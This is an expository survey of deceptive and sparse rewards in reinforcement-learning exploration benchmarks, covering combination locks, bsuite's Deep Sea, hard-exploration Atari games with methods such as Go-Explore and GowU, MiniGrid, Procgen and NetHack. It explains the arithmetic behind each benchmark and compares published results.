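A combination lock is a chain in which one action in each state moves the agent forward and every other action sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. Designers often add "antishaped" rewards, which favour the wrong moves. (The name also has another use. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), the agent guesses a three-digit code and gets feedback on each digit, with no misleading reward.)

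*Hybrid RL* (2022) describes a lock with H steps and ten actions. Each step has two good states and one bad state. In a good state, one action leads to either of the next step's two good states with equal probability. The other nine lead to the bad state, and the agent can't get back to a good state from there. Ending in a good state gives a reward of 1, and moving from a good state to the bad one gives a reward of 0.1. The agent sees a noisy encoding of its state, so it must also learn to recognise which state it is in.

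Random play opens this lock with probability (1/10)ᴴ, or once in a million episodes for H = 6. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022) uses a similar lock, with H up to 100, that gives the 0.1 reward only half the time. The lock's design comes from HOMER, an earlier exploration algorithm.

The 0.1 reward is a near distractor, and taking it is irreversible. How much it misleads depends on how the agent learns. In the *Hybrid RL* version, every failed attempt earns 0.1, whether the agent makes its mistake at the first step or the last, so an agent that compares only undiscounted total returns has no more incentive to fail early than late. The reward does mislead a Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero. Once the agent has tried a wrong action, that action's entry is 0.1, while the untried correct action's is still 0. With ε = 0.1, the chance of choosing the correct action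 falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. If this happened in all six states, the chance of opening the lock would fall from one in a million to one in a trillion.

*Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) uses a different antishaped lock. Each correct move has a penalty of 1/H, wrong moves have none, and the last correct move gives a reward of 10. The penalties add up to almost 1, about a tenth of the final reward. As in the corridor with penalties, getting further before a mistake does make the return worse, so even an agent that compares total returns learns to fail immediately.

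The two-sided lock in *DARLING* (2026), which follows an earlier construction, has a second reward that is hard to reach, which neither of the previous two designs has. The agent's first action sends it into one of two locks of equal length. One lock gives a reward of 1 at the end and the other gives 0.25, while correct moves along the way give none. An agent exploring at random is equally likely to open either lock first, so in about half of runs it will find the smaller reward first. It then has a reason to stop exploring before it has opened the other lock.

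*DARLING* also swaps the two prizes at random times during a run of 50,000 episodes. In its three settings, this happens every 76, 660 or 5,743 episodes on average. After a swap, an agent that had correctly settled on the larger prize receives the smaller one, with no sign that the other has improved. This breaks the assumption that a reward's value stays fixed, although the change does not depend on the agent's actions.

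### Deep Sea and its arithmetic

In bsuite, Deep Sea is an N × N grid. The agent starts each episode in the top left corner. At each step it drops one row and moves left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. Moving left gives no reward, and moving right gives a penalty of 0.01/N. If the agent moves right at every step, it receives an extra reward of 1, for a total of 0.99.

The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. In each state, a random but fixed rule determines which one moves it left and which moves it right, so the agent can't succeed by learning to repeat the same action. It observes its position as a list of N² numbers, with a 1 for its current cell and 0 for the rest. This gives a neural network no direct information about which cells are close together.

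Scrambling the actions does not affect random play. In every state exactly one of the two actions moves right, so a random choice moves right with probability 1/2. The agent needs N right moves in a row, and its choices are independent, so it succeeds with probability (1/2)ᴺ per episode. For N = 20 this is 1 in 1,048,576. The chance of at least one success in bsuite's 10,000 episodes is 1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.95%.

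| N | Chance of success in one episode | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 99.99% |
| 14 | 1 in 16,384 | 46% |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 0.95% |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1 in 107,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion | 1 in 113 billion |

An agent that explores systematically needs far fewer episodes. One example is tabular Q-learning with every entry starting at 2, a learning rate of 1 and no discounting. The agent keeps choosing entries that are still close to 2. At some point in each episode, it takes one that leads to the bottom of the grid or to a cell with no such entries left. That entry then drops permanently, so every episode eliminates at least one. The agent can reach N(N + 1)/2 cells, each with two actions, so it must find the prize within N(N + 1) episodes, which is 420 for N = 20 and 2,550 for N = 50.

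### The bsuite score and the 2019 results

bsuite runs an agent on the 21 even sizes from 10 to 50. The score is the share of runs in which the average regret per episode falls below 0.9 in fewer than 2ᴺ episodes, the time that random play would be expected to take. An agent that never finds the prize has an average regret of about 1.

This is a lenient standard. To bring its average regret below 0.9, an agent needs to collect the prize in only about a tenth of its episodes, so it still passes if it starts doing so consistently around episode 9,000. The limit of 2ᴺ episodes matters only at sizes 10 and 12, where it is 1,024 and 4,096, because at larger sizes it exceeds the length of the run. The score mainly measures how large a grid the agent can solve at all. An agent that solves every size up to 20 and none above it scores 6 out of 21, or 29%.

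Osband and colleagues compared DQN, Bootstrapped DQN and A2C, which learns a policy directly alongside a value function. Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well, and its learning time grew steadily enough with N that they expected it to handle grids larger than 50. They attribute DQN's very poor results on exploration tasks to its epsilon-greedy rule with ε = 5%. DQN performed much like Bootstrapped DQN on most other tasks, so the gap on Deep Sea probably comes from exploration.

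They also tested Bootstrapped DQN with ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30 networks. It could not solve the large grids with 1 or 3 networks but did so reliably with 10, and 30 were not much better. In practice, fewer networks were needed than the theoretical guarantees suggest.

A second version of the task adds random transitions and reward noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the prize and 2,000 times the penalty for a single move at N = 20. An agent can no longer recognise the prize from one success, and it may return to other states because noise made their rewards look high.

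### Results from 2026

Vashishtha tested DP-DQN on Deep Sea with a single Q-network. Before each episode, the agent generates 50 transitions between randomly chosen cells, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It trains on these and on samples of its real experience, then keeps the network fixed until the episode ends, as in posterior sampling. The generated transitions lose weight as the agent encounters outcomes it failed to predict. Thousands of uneventful episodes have little effect on that weight, so the agent does not stop exploring just because it has found nothing.

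At N = 20, all ten DP-DQN runs found the prize, on average in episode 397, and settled on the best policy by episode 602. Bootstrapped DQN with 20 networks needed 5,210 episodes, and DQN never found the prize in 10,000. At N = 50, DP-DQN took 1,925 episodes. These figures are similar to the optimistic table's limits of 420 and 2,550 episodes. Deep Sea is a small problem for an agent that can keep a separate estimate for every cell and action, so DP-DQN's achievement is getting a neural network to explore about as efficiently.

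Vashishtha reports that Bootstrapped DQN needed more than 20,000 episodes at N = 50, which appears to contradict the 2019 finding that it could solve large grids within 10,000. Part of the explanation may be that Vashishtha counts a run as solved only when the average return over 20 consecutive episodes exceeds 0.9, which requires the prize in at least 19 of them. An ensemble in which only a few networks had learned the route could meet the bsuite standard but fail this one. Differences in implementation may also matter.

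Vashishtha also varied the rewards in the invented transitions, with these results at N = 20:

| Rewards in the invented transitions | Result |
|---|---|
| Drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | Solved in every run, after 602 episodes on average |
| Normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Never solved |
| The largest of ten draws from that distribution | Solved in every run, after 612 episodes on average |
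| No invented transitions | Never solved |

The successful agents all assumed that unvisited transitions were good on average. They had no information about where the prize was, though drawing rewards from 0 to 1 requires knowing the largest possible reward. Vashishtha attributes the failure with a mean of zero to the penalty for moving right. But at N = 20 that penalty is only 0.0005 per step, which is tiny compared with a standard deviation of 1. It seems more likely that random guesses without optimism rarely favour the correct move 20 times in a row.

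### How deceptive is Deep Sea?

Osband and colleagues say Deep Sea is hard because small penalties on the way lead the agent away from the best policy, and because random play almost never reaches the prize. Only the first reason is a form of deception. The penalties total 0.01, against a prize of 1.

For a greedy learner with a table, however, any penalty makes moving right look worse, as in the corridor. Suppose N = 20, ε = 0.05 and the table starts at zero. In every state where the agent has tried moving right without success, its probability of moving right falls from 0.5 to 0.025. If this has happened in only the first five states on the route to the prize, its chance of success per episode falls from 1 in a million to 1 in 3.4 trillion. The 2ᴺ episodes that bsuite uses as its standard for dithering therefore underestimate how long this kind of agent would take. A neural network may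 not be accurate enough to detect a difference of 0.0005, in which case the agent would behave more like one that plays randomly.

The penalties for moving right are negligible for an agent with any real tendency to explore. The optimistic table loses at most 4.2 to them over its 420 episodes at N = 20, and recovers this in five episodes once it knows the route. DP-DQN's expected reward from an invented transition averages 0.5, which is 1,000 times the penalty for one move to the right. Even with only one episode left, an agent should try the route if it estimates more than a 1% chance that the prize exists. In the original corridor, where trying for the 10 means giving up a reward of 1, the chance would have to be above 10%.

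Deep Sea has two of the five patterns, a penalty along the good path and an irreversible choice, because a single move left makes the prize unreachable for the rest of the episode. It has no near distractor, no reward whose value changes and no danger around the best solution. Without the prize, an agent can earn at most zero, by always moving left.

That makes Deep Sea a good test of whether an agent can carry out a long sequence of exploratory actions, but a weak test of deception. An agent's first positive return comes from the best policy, so an agent that stops exploring once it finds any positive return would get a perfect result. The same rule would leave the agent collecting rewards of 2 in the chain, and keeping the lesser prize in about half of runs in the two-sided lock. Some agents that solve Deep Sea fail when researchers add distractor rewards to a grid.

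## Hard-exploration Atari games

The designers of Deep Sea built it to isolate one skill. Atari games have messier rewards because commercial designers wrote them for human players. Researchers run these games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which covers about 60 Atari 2600 titles. The agent sees the screen and receives each change in score as a reward. Epsilon-greedy exploration is enough for many of the games, but not for *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN still scored 0 on it after 200 million frames. This failure made the game an obvious target for new exploration methods.

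### The 2016 classification

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues sorted Atari games into easy and hard by whether local exploration, such as epsilon-greedy, leads to a high-scoring policy. They divided the easy games by whether the agent finds a "score exploit", a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. They divided the hard games by how often rewards come.

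| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| Easy, no score exploit | Boxing, Asterix, Enduro, Skiing and others |
| Easy, with a score exploit | Kung-Fu Master, Seaquest, Road Runner and others |
| Hard, dense rewards | Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist, Frostbite, H.E.R.O., Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert, Surround, Wizard of Wor, Zaxxon |
| Hard, sparse rewards | Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris, Venture |

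A score exploit is a sign of a misspecified reward.

The seven games with sparse rewards became the standard test of exploration, which may have left out some of the more deceptive games. If rewards are frequent and an epsilon-greedy agent still does not reach a high score, the rewards may be leading it away from better strategies. The ten games with dense rewards are only candidates for deceptive games, because a game can also be hard for other reasons, such as the need for precise play.

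Whether a game counts as hard exploration also depends on the learning algorithm. In Bellemare and colleagues' results, DQN averaged about 31 points on Freeway, where the maximum is 34, while A3C, a close relative of A2C, averaged 0.

### Rewards in five games

The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. To earn its first reward, the agent must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb up to a key. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Up to this point the rewards are sparse and the route is dangerous, but no other reward draws the agent away from the key.

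Later in the level, collecting immediate rewards can conflict with completing it. According to Burda and colleagues, the level contains four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, and opening a door uses up the key and earns an immediate reward. The room that completes the level lies behind two doors. An agent that opens the first four doors it finds has no keys left for those two, so to complete the level it has to pass up two rewards that are easier to reach. The easy doors act as near distractors, and using a key on them looks irreversible. RND agents rarely saved their keys. However, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) point out in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that the key in the first room reappears after a while. Wasting a key therefore delays the agent but doesn't necessarily end its chances.

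*Pitfall!* has only 32 positive rewards, all treasures, spread across 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points. *Go-Explore* (2019) says these losses discourage agents from exploring. The treasures are worth 3,500 points on average, for a maximum score of 112,000, and the game ends after twenty minutes. An agent that wanders usually loses points long before it finds a treasure. In Bellemare and colleagues' tests, A3C averaged −9 without an exploration bonus and −156 with one, apparently because the bonus led the agent into more hazards but not to any treasure.

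In *Private Eye*, the player is a detective who recovers stolen goods. The average human score is 69,571, but A3C averaged 95 without an exploration bonus and 100 with one, and Burda and colleagues report 105 for PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, without a bonus. A nearby reward that distracts the agent from later ones would produce scores like these, but they could also occur if the later rewards were merely hard to find. Neither study tested whether learning about the early reward makes the agent less likely to reach the later ones.

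The main difficulty in *Venture* is the danger around the best solution. Enemies chase the player, so the agent must search certain rooms quickly. PPO scored 0, while RND averaged 1,859, above the human average of 1,188.

*Skiing* penalizes missed gates only at the end of the run. The score is negative and falls as time passes, so skipping a gate saves time and keeps the score higher until the penalty arrives. The skier can't go back uphill for a missed gate. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) notes that the state with the best score so far in a search may therefore lead inevitably to later losses.

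| Game | Deceptive patterns | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Near distractor, irreversible choice, danger around the best solution | One key reappears, so a wasted key can be replaced |
| Pitfall! | Danger around the best solution | A careful player can avoid many or all of the penalties |
| Private Eye | Possibly a near distractor | Low scores are also consistent with rewards that are only sparse |
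| Venture | Danger around the best solution | |
| Skiing | Near distractor, cost along the good path, irreversible choice | |

By these patterns, Skiing is the clearest case of deception among the five. Bellemare and colleagues listed it as easy, but their results do not support that label. On Skiing, DQN, A3C and A3C with a bonus all failed to meet the paper's criterion of improving on random play by at least 50%.

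### Sticky actions

The original ALE is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same game. As *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) explains, an algorithm can therefore score highly by memorising a good sequence of actions and replaying it without reacting to the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced sticky actions to prevent this. With some probability, usually 0.25, the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one.

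If a memorised route contains 20 jumps that must each begin on an exact frame, and sticky actions leave each jump a 75% chance of starting on time, the chance that all 20 do is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can leave itself more room or correct its position after a delay. Sticky actions therefore greatly reduce the scores of algorithms that exploit determinism but do little harm to DQN.

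Sticky actions do not change the rewards, so a nearby distractor remains just as tempting. But they make hazards more dangerous, because an agent may keep walking briefly after it has chosen to stop. Scores with and without sticky actions are not comparable, and Ecoffet and colleagues excluded results obtained without sticky actions when they determined the best previous scores.

### From pseudo-counts to Agent57

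Bellemare and colleagues made the first large advance on *Montezuma's Revenge* by adding an exploration bonus based on pseudo-counts to DQN. After 50 million frames, DQN had seen two rooms without the bonus and 15 with it. With the bonus, it averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames. Two years later, random network distillation (RND) averaged 8,152, compared with a human average of 4,753. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, but RND scored −3 on *Pitfall!*.

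Ecoffet and colleagues argue that agents with exploration bonuses lose track of promising places, or fail to get back to them because they keep taking random actions on the way. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, shrinks each screen image until similar images look the same and treats each distinct result as a cell. It keeps an archive of the best route found to each cell. It repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it by restoring the saved game state, and takes 100 actions, usually repeating the previous one but occasionally choosing at random. It adds any new cells to the archive and replaces a stored route when it finds a better one.

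This search produces routes that work only in a deterministic game, so a second phase trains a policy that can handle sticky actions. The policies averaged 43,791 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, 6,954 on *Pitfall!* and 95,756 on *Private Eye*. On *Skiing* they averaged −3,660, above the human average of −4,336. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined the cells by room, position and, for *Montezuma's Revenge*, level and keys held, the averages rose to 1,731,645 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 102,571 on *Pitfall!*. They also built a version that returns to a cell by playing the game instead of restoring a saved state. With the same information about the games, it averaged 97,728 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall!*, so a large part of the advantage does not depend on restoring states.

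*Agent57* (2020) exceeded the average human score on all 57 games of a standard set without restoring saved states. It trains a family of policies that range from strongly exploratory to purely reward-seeking and learns which to use. Its average score on *Skiing* was −4,203, just above the human average. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the evaluation did not use sticky actions.

Agent57 also needed a lot of experience. On Alien, one of the hard games with dense rewards, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57's average score was 3,094 after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. The paper's own agent, MEME, averaged 41,049 after 200 million frames.

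### GowU

GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty), which Mhammedi and Cohan published in May 2026, has the highest scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Venture* reached without game-specific information. Like Go-Explore, it first searches for good routes and then trains a policy to follow them. The search involves no policy learning.

It uses 128 particles in four groups of 32. A particle is a copy of the game in some state, together with the score it has accumulated. The search repeats these steps:

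1. Each particle picks a random action and holds it for 5 to 15 steps on *Montezuma's Revenge*, or 10 to 20 on the other two games. At each step there is a 20% chance of substituting a random action. A particle stops early if it earns a reward.
2. A particle that loses a life counts as dead. On *Pitfall!*, so does one that loses any points. The algorithm saves the state of each survivor in a tree that records which earlier state it came from.
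3. The winner is the survivor with the highest accumulated reward. If several are tied, the algorithm picks the one whose state is most novel, as measured by the RND prediction error.
4. Dead particles restart from the winner's state, while the other survivors continue from where they are. If a whole group has died, each particle instead returns to a randomly chosen earlier state on its own branch.
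5. After 10 to 20 rounds (6 to 16 on *Venture*), the whole group moves to its current winner's state. Any group whose best score is below the best in the entire search restarts from the overall winner.

If three particles survive with scores of 400, 400 and 300, the search selects the more novel of the two with 400, even if the third is more novel than both. Rewards are so rare in these games that most particles are tied most of the time, and the choice then depends on novelty. When Mhammedi and Cohan chose among the survivors at random instead, the search did not complete the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

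They illustrate the benefit of restarting dead particles with a tree. At each level of the tree, a particle on the correct path continues along it with probability 1/2 and otherwise enters a trap. Two-thirds of the particles in traps die at each step, and copies of survivors replace them. If x is the share of particles on the correct path, the expected share at the next level is

x′ = 3x / (2(1 + 2x)).

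Starting from x = 1, this falls to 1/2, then 3/8, and approaches 1/4 without going below it. A single random walker would have to choose correctly at every level, and its chance of doing so for 20 levels is about one in a million. Copying survivors helps only because the traps are deadly. If particles could survive in them indefinitely, x would halve at every level.

After the search, Mhammedi and Cohan take the highest-scoring route from each of ten runs and train a policy with the backward algorithm. The agent starts near the end of a section of the route and learns, using PPO, to earn at least as much as the route did from there. When it succeeds in at least 20% of attempts, the algorithm moves the starting point back. For attempts that start at the beginning of the game, the required success rate is 95%. On *Pitfall!*, an attempt counts as a success even if it scores up to 1,500 points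 less than the route.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GowU, routes found by the search | 98,249 | 54,440 | 5,012 |
| GowU, final policy | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |
| Go-Explore, no game-specific cells | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | about 14,517 | about 16,211 | about 2,328 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |

Mhammedi and Cohan read scores off a graph for BYOL-Hindsight, a bonus method designed to cope with random outcomes. On each game, even the worst of GowU's ten training runs beat every baseline. The final policies outscore the routes they learned from, partly because each run could draw on ten routes and keep improving on them.

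The comparison with RND, MEME and BYOL-Hindsight is uneven because GowU must be able to restore saved states during the search and while training the policy, though not when the finished policy plays. Go-Explore also restores states, but it searches a deterministic game, whereas GowU uses sticky actions throughout. GowU's search takes 400 to 600 million frames per run, and training the policy takes another 15 to 20 billion.

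### What GowU's success implies about deception

GowU ranks particles by accumulated reward first, which works poorly when rewards are deceptive. Suppose the six-step corridor had 1,000 steps, and going left at the start led to a closed room with a reward of 1. The first particle to enter would become the winner. The rest of its group would soon join it, and the other groups would follow because their scores were lower. Nothing in the room would kill the particles, so none would return to an earlier state, and the search would never reach the large reward. Mhammedi and Cohan exclude this case by assuming that progress remains possible from every surviving state except those in which death is already certain.

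Penalties along the corridor would cause a similar failure. If each move to the right reduced the score by 0.1, the particles that had moved least would have the highest scores. Under the *Pitfall!* rule, every particle that moved right would die.

GowU's success therefore suggests that these three games seldom require an agent to give up reward now to earn more later. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and Mhammedi and Cohan did not test it directly. The evidence is strongest for *Pitfall!*. The search discarded every particle that lost points, yet its routes still collected an average of 54,440, nearly half the maximum. So an agent can reach a large share of the treasure without losing points. The final policies earned 91% of the maximum. However, Mhammedi and Cohan turned off the twenty-minute timer during the search. With the timer running, a detour for a nearby treasure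 could leave the agent too little time for others.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, giving up reward can sometimes be useful, as when an agent saves its keys. GowU could avoid this problem because the first key reappears, and some of its best policies move back and forth between the first room and the next until it does. Ecoffet and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly by making their highest-scoring version of Go-Explore favour states with the most keys at a given location, which rewards an agent for saving them.

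One reward did trap GowU. Mhammedi and Cohan discovered a bug in a room with a rolling skull, where an agent carrying a key can jump from a rope, touch a platform, lose the key and collect a reward. It can then fetch the key when it reappears and repeat this indefinitely without leaving the level. Mhammedi and Cohan had to add a rule that detects the trick and declares the particle dead. The loop is deceptive if it yields less reward than continuing the game, and an exploit of a misspecified reward if it yields more. In either case, a search that puts reward first keeps returning to it.

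Mhammedi and Cohan did not test GowU on *Skiing*, where its ranking would probably fail. Because the score falls as time passes, the leading particle would tend to be the one that had spent the least time on the slope, regardless of its position. The *Pitfall!* rule would kill every particle as soon as it lost a point for time. Go-Explore's better-than-human result on *Skiing* is more informative about deception, because its archive keeps places with lower scores and it judges a complete run by its final score.

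### Bonuses across the whole suite

Games with little deception can still be a good test of exploration, provided that success on them carries over to others. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, examined this by adding different bonuses to the same learner. They used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with sticky actions and the same training budget for every method. Following common practice, they first tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*. These are average scores after 50 million frames on the seven hard games with sparse rewards:

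| Game | Epsilon-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 |
| Freeway | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 |
| Pitfall! | −4 | −4 | −14 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 |
| Solaris | 2,273 | 2,347 | 1,921 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 |

After 200 million frames on *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND did no better than the older pseudo-count bonus, with both averaging close to 5,000 points. On the other six games, Taïga and colleagues saw no advantage for the bonuses over epsilon-greedy, which did best on *Gravitar*. Epsilon-greedy Rainbow also beat the human average on *Venture*, where weaker learners had scored almost nothing. For some games that were hard in 2016, a better learning algorithm apparently helped more than a better way to explore.

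Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped mainly on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Elsewhere their gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and they helped no more on hard games than on easy ones. Only NoisyNets, which adds learned amounts of random noise to the network's weights and uses no bonus, meaningfully improved overall performance. It did worse than most of the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Tuning on that game could explain this pattern, since settings that suit a game with almost no rewards may produce too much exploration in other games. Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned RND and one pseudo-count method on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. Scores rose on these games, and the pseudo-count method's advantage over epsilon-greedy on Seaquest grew from 120% to 140%. But the bonuses still had little value on most other games, so the choice of tuning games does not fully explain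 the pattern. Training for 1 billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except for RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Taïga and colleagues conclude that good results on this one game may have hidden how slowly exploration research was progressing.

Their experiments test the bonuses alone, not how well the full published agents explore. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges that it left out other techniques that were critical to RND's original results. Rainbow may also already provide some of the benefit of a bonus, because it replays surprising experiences more often and so learns more from a rare reward. The curves for individual games average only five runs, far fewer than the 100 that Jordan and colleagues recommend, so small differences between methods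 are weak evidence that one is better.

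## Procedurally generated worlds

*Montezuma's Revenge* has the same rooms in every game, so a route that once led to the key always leads there, and Go-Explore and GowU rely on this. In a procedurally generated environment, an algorithm builds a new layout, usually for every episode, from a few settings and a random seed. Researchers score the agent on its average return across many layouts. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, credit this approach with producing agents that can handle a range of levels instead of particular ones.

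New layouts also undermine exploration methods that count states. Suppose a room has 13 × 13 free cells, and the generator places the agent, a key and a goal in three different cells at random. This gives 169 × 168 × 167, or about 4.7 million, starting arrangements, and an agent that plays 10,000 episodes sees at most 0.2% of them. Almost every state in a new episode therefore starts with a count of zero. A count-based bonus can still discourage the agent from revisiting states within an episode, but it carries over almost nothing from earlier episodes.

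Researchers have responded with bonuses that don't depend on the agent encountering exactly the same state again. RIDE, for example, rewards actions that cause a large change in the agent's learned summary of its surroundings, and reduces the reward for repeat visits.

Rewards can still be deceptive when the layout changes between levels. If every level has a small prize near the start, the agent can't memorise a route, but its neural network can learn to look for that prize and stop early, even in levels it has never seen.

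### MiniGrid

MiniGrid is a library of small grid tasks in which the agent turns, walks, carries objects and opens doors, often seeing only the part of the grid in front of it. Depending on the task, a generator varies the rooms, the objects or the agent's starting position. In DoorKey, for example, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square in the next room. EnvPool, a library that runs many environments in parallel, lists 81 tasks in MiniGrid 3.0.0, plus 96 from BabyAI, an extension with written instructions.

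The standard reward for success, as given in *BabyAI* (2018), is

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (step_count / max_steps)

and failure earns zero. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that finishes at step 20 receives 0.82, and one that finishes at step 100 receives 0.1. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Minigrid & Miniworld*, confirm that by default the reward is non-zero only when the agent accomplishes its mission. Picking up the key or opening the door earns nothing.

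The standard tasks are therefore sparse and contain no distractor rewards. Some include irreversible mistakes, but no reward encourages the agent to make them. Stepping into lava, for example, ends the episode with zero reward, according to *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent also gets zero if it runs out of time. The formula does allow mild deception, because an agent that first finds a 40-step route earns 0.64 and may never look for the 20-step route worth 0.82.

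Dynamic-Obstacles is an exception to the usual reward rule. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) describes it as a room with moving obstacles, where a collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. If success is worth 0.9 and every failed attempt ends in a collision, heading for the goal is better than turning on the spot for zero reward only when the agent succeeds in more than 53% of attempts. An agent early in training succeeds less often than that, so it may learn to stay put before it learns to dodge. This is an example of the fifth pattern on the list, danger around the best solution.

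MiniGrid tests whether an agent can carry out a sequence of unrewarded steps in an unfamiliar layout. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) reported that existing methods could already solve all of MiniGrid's tasks. Researchers still use it to develop exploration methods, and some have used it to search automatically for new intrinsic rewards. Its tasks almost never require an agent to pass up one reward to find another.

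### Procgen and the missing random baseline

Procgen is a set of 16 arcade-style games with generated layouts, textures and object positions. It mainly tests generalisation. Researchers typically train an agent on 200 levels, test it on new ones from the same generator, and report the generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the new ones.

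The reward rules differ from game to game. Heist gives a reward of 10 for stealing a gem from behind locked doors and no other reward, so it has no distractor. Bigfish has two of the deceptive patterns. The player earns a small reward for each smaller fish it eats and a large one for outgrowing all the others, but touching a larger fish is fatal. A fish that would kill the player early on can become food later, and the player must avoid dangerous fish on the way to the large reward. The small rewards still lead toward the large one, because the player grows by eating.

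Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, points out that researchers almost always report the gap without saying how well random play does on the same levels. An agent that has learned nothing has a gap of about zero, the same as one that has mastered every level. Keshari measured random play in eight of the games and compared it with agents trained by PPO for 8 million steps, using six runs per game. At test time, an agent can either sample actions with the probabilities its policy gives them or always take the most probable action. These are average returns on new levels for five of the games:

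| Game | Random play | Trained agent, sampled actions | Trained agent, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

On Heist, the trained agent did no better than random play on new levels. Longer training raised its return on the training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but its return on new levels was only 3.00. The gap of 3.94 between training and new levels shows how much the agent learned about its 200 training levels, but without a random-play baseline, readers can't see that none of this measurably transferred. Random play finished about 32% of the new Heist levels, so the gem is not very hard to find in many of them.

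The results for Miner depend on how the agent chooses actions. The same trained networks scored five times as much as random play when they sampled actions, and about half as much when they always took the most probable one. Keshari suggests that an agent without randomness may repeat a failing sequence of moves forever, while an occasional random action would break the loop. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions did not help, which counts against another possible explanation, that several of Procgen's 15 actions often do the same thing and so split the probability of a good move between them. If Keshari is right, random actions help at test time in some of the same ways that dithering helps in training.

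Keshari also checked the published code of twelve earlier projects. Eleven of them tested on new levels, and all eleven sampled actions, at least for agents of this type, but nine did so without an explicit setting in their evaluation code. Keshari's agents were weaker than those from standard training runs, so their scores are weak evidence of how well Procgen agents can perform, but the problem with the gap does not depend on the agents' strength.

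### NetHack and its score

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game with more than 50 generated levels. To win, the player must descend to the bottom, retrieve a special object and escape. The NetHack Learning Environment runs the full game, which tests exploration, planning and knowledge of how hundreds of objects and monsters interact. Meta AI defined seven smaller tasks to measure progress, such as descending the stairs or taking a pet deeper into the dungeon while keeping it alive.

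One of these tasks rewards the agent for increasing the game's score. During play, the score consists mainly of gold, four points for each experience point, and 50 points for each new dungeon level reached, with an extra 1,000 for each level beyond the twentieth, up to a limit. Killing a newt, one of the weakest monsters, gives one experience point. An agent can therefore earn 52 points by killing 13 newts without leaving the first level, slightly more than it would for reaching a new level.

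The score rewards play that does not advance the game, so it is a misspecified reward if the aim is to win. If the aim is to maximize the score itself, the reward is correct but may be deceptive. Safe kills and nearby gold can distract the agent from the largest bonuses, which lie in levels where a weak character quickly dies. But fighting weak monsters can also be the right preparation for those levels, so an agent that spends time near the surface is not necessarily stuck.

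In a 2021 competition, hand-written programs outscored the learned agents, and no entry came close to winning the game.

### MiniHack

Samvelyan and colleagues built MiniHack so that researchers could study parts of NetHack separately. It uses NetHack's monsters, objects and rules in small custom levels. The default reward is 1 for reaching the stairs down, with a small penalty for actions that do not advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall. Most of the navigation tasks therefore have sparse rewards, as in MiniGrid.

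The skill tasks are hard because they have 75 actions and an agent must often combine several. To put on a ring, it has to choose the command, then the ring, then a hand. If only one action is right at each stage, a random agent succeeds with probability (1/75)³, or once in about 420,000 attempts. Samvelyan and colleagues note that most leading exploration bonuses reward new states, whereas these tasks also require trying new actions in familiar states.

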